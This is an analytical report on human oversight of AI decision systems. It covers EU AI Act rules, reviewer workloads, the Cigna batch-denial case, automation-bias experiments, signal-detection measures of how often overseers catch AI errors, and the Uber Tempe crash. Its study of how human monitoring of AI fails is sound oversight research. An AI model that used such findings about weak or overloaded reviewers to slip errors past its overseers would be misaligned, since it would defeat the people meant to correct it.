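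One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but her argument also applies to the complaint that Article 14 is too vague, because the amendments did not change its wording.

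### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to judge that wording. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person can do this reliably only if four conditions are met.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to set aside its recommendation and report the problem. If the button does not work or nobody reads the report, the overseer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

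The overseer also needs "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She does not need to know everything about the system.

An overseer needs self-control, which means that she can choose a course of action and carry it through. She may lack it if she has barely slept. Even an alert, well-trained overseer may lack it if her job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles and almost nothing happens, because her attention will drift.

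The last condition is fitting intentions. The overseer must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone involved. Some overseers may not care about the risks, or may have a reason to ignore them. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist who has all the power, knowledge and self-control needed to oversee a university admissions system, but overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

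They find that Article 14 reflects the first three conditions fairly well. The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand it and interpret its output correspond to knowledge. Article 26 adds competence and authority. They are less satisfied with the list itself, which mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with open-ended ones, such as a proper understanding of limitations. It includes automation bias but omits other biases, fatigue and the system's inputs. A caseworker could interpret a score of 0.8 correctly and still wrongly refuse a claim because someone had uploaded another person's payslip.

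The match on self-control looks weaker than suggested. An override button gives the caseworker a choice, but whether she can still concentrate on her sixtieth file depends on her hours, her breaks and how monotonous the work is. The provider cannot build these conditions into the software. Article 26 requires the deployer to provide "necessary support", which could cover them, but the article does not define the term.

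Fitting intentions have, in their words, "little direct equivalent" in the Act, because it regulates what people do, not what they want. They point out that heavy fines encourage compliance. But the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, so the threat of a fine changes a benefits caseworker's incentives only if her employer passes it on. Often the employer itself gives the overseer conflicting goals. In one of their examples, a hiring manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI system's ranking. These goals conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. The caseworker has the same problem if her agency also judges her by how much money she saves.

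An organisation could satisfy a checklist based on Article 14 without meeting all four conditions. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) propose seven checks for human agency and oversight. An assessor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take control at any time, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and that the logs would reveal tampering. Their scheme classes all seven checks as controls, such as procedures and documents, rather than as tests that measure how something performs. An agency could therefore pass them with a caseworker who spends one minute on each file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the alternative of measuring whether the oversight works, which takes far more resources.

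### How much time review takes

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system proposes refusing 10,000 claims a year. To review a refusal, a caseworker opens the file, compares the payslips with the declared income and sometimes phones the claimant. If this takes 20 minutes on average, the reviews take about 3,333 hours a year. A full-time employee works roughly 1,700 hours a year, so the agency needs two people. If each review takes one minute, the reviews take about 167 hours, and one person could finish them in under five weeks.

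| What caseworkers review | Cases a year | Minutes per case | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposed refusal, briefly | 10,000 | 1 | 167 | 0.1 |
| Every proposed refusal, in full | 10,000 | 20 | 3,333 | 2 |
| Every refusal, plus a random 5% of approvals | 14,500 | 20 | 4,833 | 3 |
| Every claim | 100,000 | 20 | 33,333 | 20 |

Checking only refusals misses mistakes in approvals. The system may pay a claimant too little, or pay someone who is not entitled and may later have to return the money. Reviewing every claim would catch more of these mistakes, but it would take about 20 staff and use up much of the saving the agency hoped for. Checking a random sample of approvals as well as the refusals takes only one more person. The sample does not protect most claimants, but it lets the agency estimate how often the system gets approvals wrong.

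If the agency hires one reviewer instead of two, each refusal gets about ten minutes rather than 20. The same happens if a recession doubles the number of refusals and the agency keeps its two reviewers, so the review can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and an agency would have to time the work on real files before setting its budget. It would also have to allow for training and for the time reviewers spend explaining their decisions.

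Software can save time by choosing which cases a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set contains a single answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. But with a 95 per cent guarantee, the right answer could be missing from the set in about 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims, and any of those with only one answer in the set would be decided wrongly without a caseworker seeing them.

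### Doctors who signed denials in batches

A case from American health insurance shows how little time a formal review can take. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a claim-review system at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's list, known as PXDX, matched diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for them. Software flagged claims that did not match, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

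Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours rejecting 300,000 claims, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, the same claims would have taken 100,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her more than 23 years at 20 minutes each. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty denials took ten seconds.

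Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The company declined to give further details. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the 300,000 denials do not show what share of patients it turned down.

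One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX denial.

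The denials were profitable partly because review was fast. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to turn down about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said the usual review, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. On those figures, paying the claims would have cost Cigna less than reviewing them that way.

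Cigna's doctors had medical training and the formal authority to approve a claim. If the former employees are right, the doctors had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it, so by Sterz and colleagues' standard they had causal power without knowledge. As with Robodebt, the software was simple, since PXDX was essentially a list.

### California's rule for medical decisions

California has since passed a law on the use of AI in such reviews, SB 1120, which its sponsor calls the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI in the review process, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

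Doctors at Cigna already signed each denial, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, too little time to read a medical history. A rule that only required a doctor to make the decision would therefore have changed little. Two other parts of California's law matter more. The professional must make an individual determination for each member of a health plan, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). The professional must also have reviewed the person's medical history and other records, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

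California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to show that a particular doctor did not do the reading. Timestamps would be the natural evidence. The entry *California SB 1120* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists auditability among the requirements for insurers that use AI in these reviews.

California also saves clinicians' time by reserving only the unfavourable decisions for them. The benefits agency would save time in the same way by reviewing 10,000 refusals instead of 100,000 claims.

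### How an overseer loses authority she has on paper

Targets are one reason an overseer may rarely override the system, even when she has the right to do so and enough time on average. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. Suppose the benefits agency expects a caseworker to finish 24 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 20 minutes. Accepting a refusal takes one click, but overriding it requires a report that takes half an hour. Each override puts her a file and a half behind, and she has to make up the time, probably by reading other files less carefully.

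Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must justify each override may let an output stand when they think they cannot explain their doubts well enough. Yet the agency needs those explanations to find faults in the system. It could ask the caseworker for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects the output, so that accepting is no longer easier.

Managers' reactions matter as much as the formal rules. If a manager questions every override and never questions an acceptance, caseworkers will soon learn that accepting is safer. They can blame the system for a wrong acceptance, but a wrong override is their own mistake. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that relying on the machine becomes a rational choice under time pressure, productivity targets and pressure from superiors. Telling staff to be more vigilant will not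 help much if the agency keeps rewarding them for agreeing with the system.

Overseers can also lose the skill they need to disagree with the system. In Spatola's research, people's reliance grew more over time with tools that gave direct answers than with tools that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. Spatola describes these results in an opinion article without giving figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is or how quickly it would appear among caseworkers. New staff may be especially vulnerable, because those who have only seen claims with a recommendation attached have had little practice judging claims without one.

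One remedy is to have caseworkers reach their own view before they see the system's output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, although people like such systems less. Training with deliberate system errors can also help caseworkers recognise similar errors later. Both measures take time away from ordinary files. If the agency's reviewers decided 500 of the 10,000 refusals without seeing the recommendation, and each took 40 minutes instead of 20, the extra work would come to 167 hours a year, the same time it would take to give all 10,000 refusals a one-minute check.

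## How well people catch AI errors

The benefits agency can give its caseworkers training, authority and 20 minutes for each file and still not know how many of the system's wrong refusals they will catch. Researchers have tested radiologists, bankers, law students and others on comparable tasks, and the share of errors people caught ranged from very few to most. Comparing the results requires counting two kinds of mistake separately.

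### Hit rates and false override rates

A caseworker who reviews proposed refusals can err by letting a wrong one through or overturning a correct one. Her hit rate is the share of wrong refusals she catches, and her false override rate is the share of correct refusals she overturns. If she overturned every refusal, both rates would be 100 per cent.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise. Suppose each file makes the caseworker suspicious to some degree. Wrong refusals tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but some correct refusals look more suspicious than some wrong ones. How well she does depends partly on her sensitivity, meaning how different the two kinds of refusal look to her, and partly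 on her threshold, meaning how suspicious she has to be before she objects.

The formula for sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 50 per cent, z is zero, and for anything lower it is negative. A caseworker with a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 5 per cent has a d′ of −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39. Someone who overrode refusals at random would have a d′ of zero, because she would override wrong and correct refusals at the same rate.

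In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) calculate the threshold as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false override rate)], which gives about 0.95 for this caseworker. A positive value means that she needs fairly strong evidence before she objects. If her manager urged her to object more readily, until c fell to zero, her hit rate would rise to about 76 per cent and her false override rate to about 24 per cent. She would catch almost twice as many errors without getting any better at recognising them.

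An overseer can also reject a wrong output by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, therefore records whether a model that rejects a wrong output also names the actual fault. An agency could check its caseworkers' written reasons in the same way.

### When review adds more mistakes than it removes

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals the system proposes each year are wrong. Caseworkers with a 40 per cent hit rate catch 400 of them and miss 600. With a 5 per cent false override rate, they also overturn 450 of the 9,000 correct refusals, so the agency pays 450 people who are not entitled to the money. The agency makes 1,050 mistakes in total, 50 more than it would have made without any review.

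Now suppose the provider improves the system so that only 100 refusals are wrong, and the caseworkers perform as before. They catch 40 errors and overturn 495 correct refusals.

| | 1,000 refusals wrong | 100 refusals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals caught | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong refusals that still go out | 600 | 60 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 450 | 495 |
| Mistakes without review | 1,000 | 100 |
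| Mistakes after review | 1,050 | 555 |
| Break-even harm ratio | 1.1 | 12.4 |

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone wrongly refused may lose her home, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money. With the original system, review prevents 400 wrongful refusals but causes 450 wrongful payments, so it reduces total harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 450/400, or about 1.1, times as bad as a wrongful payment. Most people would probably accept that it is. With the improved system, the ratio has to exceed 495/40, or about 12.4. A wrongful refusal may be that much worse when the claimant is facing eviction, but this is harder to believe of every claim.

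If p is the share of refusals that are wrong, the break-even ratio is ((1 − p) × false override rate) / (p × hit rate). If the agency considered the two mistakes equally bad, these caseworkers would reduce total harm only if more than about 11 per cent of the refusals were wrong.

The agency would have trouble seeing this in its records. After the improvement, the share of overrides that were justified would fall from 47 per cent to 7 per cent, but there would still be 535 overrides, down from 850, which might look like healthy scrutiny.

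The example assumes that caseworkers keep checking as carefully when errors become rare, and it leaves out the time they spend checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) accounts for that time, using a financial brief with nine figures. If checking each figure takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking every figure saves time only when more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contain an error. The paper tested an AI reviewer on this task and found that it checked more when told that errors were more common. We don't know how closely caseworkers would follow the same logic, and they would rarely know the true error rate.

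### Automation bias

People who rely too much on a machine make errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem it did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from research on older forms of automation. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she confirms the system's wrong refusal, and an error of omission if she overlooks an underpayment because the system raised no warning.

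In the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45.5 per cent.

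These results show that expertise gives only partial protection, but they are a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. The radiologists did not read any mammograms unaided in the experiment, so it is unclear how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the researchers simulated the AI system, gave it a far higher error rate than real products have, and put no patients at risk.

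Sánchez also describes a small study of omissions that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

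Experience made more difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI mistook a harmless feature for an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the scans as unremarkable when working alone but only 23 per cent after seeing the AI's mark. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition, so the contrast with mammography may be partly chance.

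The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The benefits agency also discourages corrections when it demands a half-hour report for each override. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to vary with the task.

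Some of this behaviour may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A second caseworker who sees the first one's decision may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the system's recommendation.

### Discriminatory advice

An AI recommendation can be accurate and still unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how many unfair outputs an overseer catches.

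In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, and earned more if that applicant had performed well.

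Some professionals chose without AI. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair model removed this tendency, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the results, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

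Yet the participants did not defer much to the system. Even when it clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the system, but they did not single out its discriminatory recommendations. An agency that saw frequent overrides in its logs could easily mistake them for effective oversight.

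Participants' incentives may explain part of this. The generic models predicted performance with about 91 per cent accuracy, against 84.5 per cent for the fair ones, so a participant who cared about pay had some reason to accept the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

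Professionals can also come to ignore a tool over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a new risk-assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old habits.

### When the system is better than the reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the benefits caseworker does.

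People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, they improved by 0.46 standard deviations when they used it. Adding a person to an AI that was better than people lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

One team's experiments illustrate both results. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for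 deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The loss of 0.54 in this meta-analysis is relative to the AI working alone, so *Humanwashing* is wrong to infer from it that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the benefits example, improving the system cuts the mistakes that remain after review from 1,050 to 555, even though the reviewers' contribution gets worse.

All of these experiments are at least three years old. Today's systems would beat people on many more of the tasks, so the average for current models could be quite different.

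### Experiments with language models

In an early trial of a large language model, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with conventional resources only and some with GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, their median scores were 74 and 76 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. They may have written poor prompts or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

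Later results are more favourable to combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors change their minds. 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After committing to an answer, they saw one from an AI system called CORA and the medical texts it cited, and judged whether each text supported CORA's answer. They could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

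In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or about 65 per cent. This probably overstates their ability to catch errors, because it leaves out questions that both the doctor and CORA got wrong. The doctors resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited texts supported it, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. The result is still worrying, because many people regard citations as the main protection against a language model's errors.

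Citations seem to have worked better in a study of American courts. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

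The researchers then trained 66 law students to review such cases, and gave some of them recommendations from a language model with links to the relevant lines in the court filings. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26 per cent less time. They rejected 82 per cent of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 73 per cent for students without AI, and accepted 91 per cent of the cases without such defects, compared with 82 per cent. Since both rates improved, the assisted students were better at telling the cases apart, not just more suspicious. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison included only 11 serious defects.

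Those figures are for defects in the filings, not errors by the AI. But the students also caught most of the AI's mistakes. They were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference could be due to chance. The links probably helped because a student could open the filing and see whether it contained the date or the balance. By contrast, a passage in a medical textbook can be about the right disease without showing that the diagnosis is correct.

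*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to the benefits example. Experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. At these rates, caseworkers would catch 440 of the agency's 1,000 wrong refusals but also overturn 900 correct ones. Review would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal did at least about twice as much harm as a wrongful payment.

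Most of these studies used models well behind the best now available. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but an agency can't tell from that whether the remaining ones are easier or harder to notice. The settings are also artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of made-up checking tasks, which leave out much of what overseers do at work.

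### When people add value

People have an obvious advantage when they have information that the system lacks. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes a 2020 paper in which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied this at an American child-welfare hotline. Staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account. A benefits caseworker who phones the claimant has a similar advantage over one who looks only at the data the system used.

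Software can also direct people to the cases where they are most useful. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the clinic generally assigned one radiologist to those with low scores and two to those with high scores. In standard reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Both methods correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. No group was screened by AI alone, so the trial does not show how much the radiologists contributed, but it shows that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can work in routine care.

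Just displaying the system's confidence may help less. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. They favor giving each the parts of the task it does best, but only three of their 106 experiments divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

Having caseworkers reach their own view before they see the recommendation may also help. In a related study, Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those working alone. People given tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, needed about as much evidence as those working alone. Knowing more about the task made people better at it, but those who saw a recommendation still accepted a theme on weaker evidence.

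People using the tools spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a plain recommendation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Deciding first is not a complete remedy either. All the doctors in the CORA study committed to an answer before seeing the system's, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one.

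### Explanations and training

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average, although legislators often hope they will help overseers spot mistakes. An explanation can even make matters worse by convincingly justifying a wrong answer. In Benk and Miller's study, the threshold shifted most when the recommendation came with an explanation.

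*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. This fits the court study, and it suggests that the benefits agency should ask its provider for explanations that caseworkers can check. "Income inconsistent with declaration" gives the caseworker a reason to agree, but a link to the payslip and the line that the system read as monthly income would let her see whether the system misread it.

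The evidence that general AI training helps is weak. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without the errors. The training did not prevent this harm, though it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Sterz and colleagues also find that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies.

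There is also some evidence that staff lose skill after working with AI. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. In procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Changes in the mix of patients could explain some of this decline.

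### The case for full automation

If the system is more accurate alone than with a reviewer, there is a serious argument for removing the reviewer, and it becomes stronger as AI improves. With the better benefits system, case-by-case review increases the number of mistakes from 100 to 555 and costs two salaries. The agency could spend that money on appeals, or on reviewing the claims about which the system is least certain. Routine review is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy when the task is narrow and has a clear right answer, and independent tests show that the system is far better at it than the available staff.

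One possible defence of review is that the two mistakes do unequal harm. Another is that review can serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving the claimant a hearing, though a legislature that keeps it for that reason should not expect it to catch many errors.

Researchers can tell whether the system is better because they choose tasks with known answers, but an agency often learns that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The case is a reason not to rely on a provider's accuracy figures, but it doesn't show that human reviewers would solve the problem, because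 clinicians who saw one patient at a time had not recognised how poor the model was. The EDPS also thinks that adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes by itself, and the researcher Ben Green would shift the main burden from individual reviewers to institutions.

The agency can at least test its own reviewers. It could mix 100 refusals it knows are wrong into their ordinary work, and remove them before any letters go out. If the reviewers caught 40, their true hit rate on errors of that kind would probably be between 30 and 50 per cent. The agency would also need a few hundred refusals it knows are correct to measure the false override rate, because small differences in that rate change the break-even ratio a lot. With 1,000 wrong refusals a year and a 40 per cent hit rate, a false override rate of 2 per cent gives a break-even ratio of 0.45, and a rate of 8 per cent gives 1.8.

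## Who answers when oversight fails

Even good overseers miss some errors. In the benefits example, caseworkers catch 40 per cent of wrong refusals and miss 600 a year, any one of which could make someone lose her home. The caseworker is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the file. The managers who set her caseload and the provider that built the system are less visibly connected to the decision.

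A legislature can make any of these people answer for the harm. A criminal court can punish them, a regulator can fine them or ban them from their profession, and a civil court can make them compensate the victim. Such rules work badly if the person liable had no power to prevent the harm, or if the victim cannot prove her case. They can also backfire if they let an organisation escape liability by adding a token overseer.

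### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

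One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the tank reading they inferred it from was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline.

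Aviation rules direct blame towards the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software does most of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had little experience outside highly automated Airbuses. Elish argues that because the autopilot had done what its certification required, the pilots were the only part of the system that could be said to have malfunctioned.

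Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing technicians that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer. People seem more likely to blame operators when an accident becomes famous overnight and the operators appear to have had a chance to stop it.

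Elish studied how the public assigns blame, not how courts assign liability, and she relied on a few well-known accidents. Her work therefore doesn't show how often operators take blame they don't deserve. When she published, it was still unclear whether prosecutors would charge the driver in her most recent case, a fatal crash in Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

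*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash, leaving that to Vasquez. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, a speed at which a car travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds.

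A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for about five seconds and then up about one second before impact. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used. The NTSB concluded an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

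The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber:

- Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing them.
- It had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- It could check recordings to see whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely did.
- It had not done enough about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a machine usually works.

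Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of self-driving cars. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made the factory-fitted safety systems available again, all of which it could have done before Vasquez started her shift.

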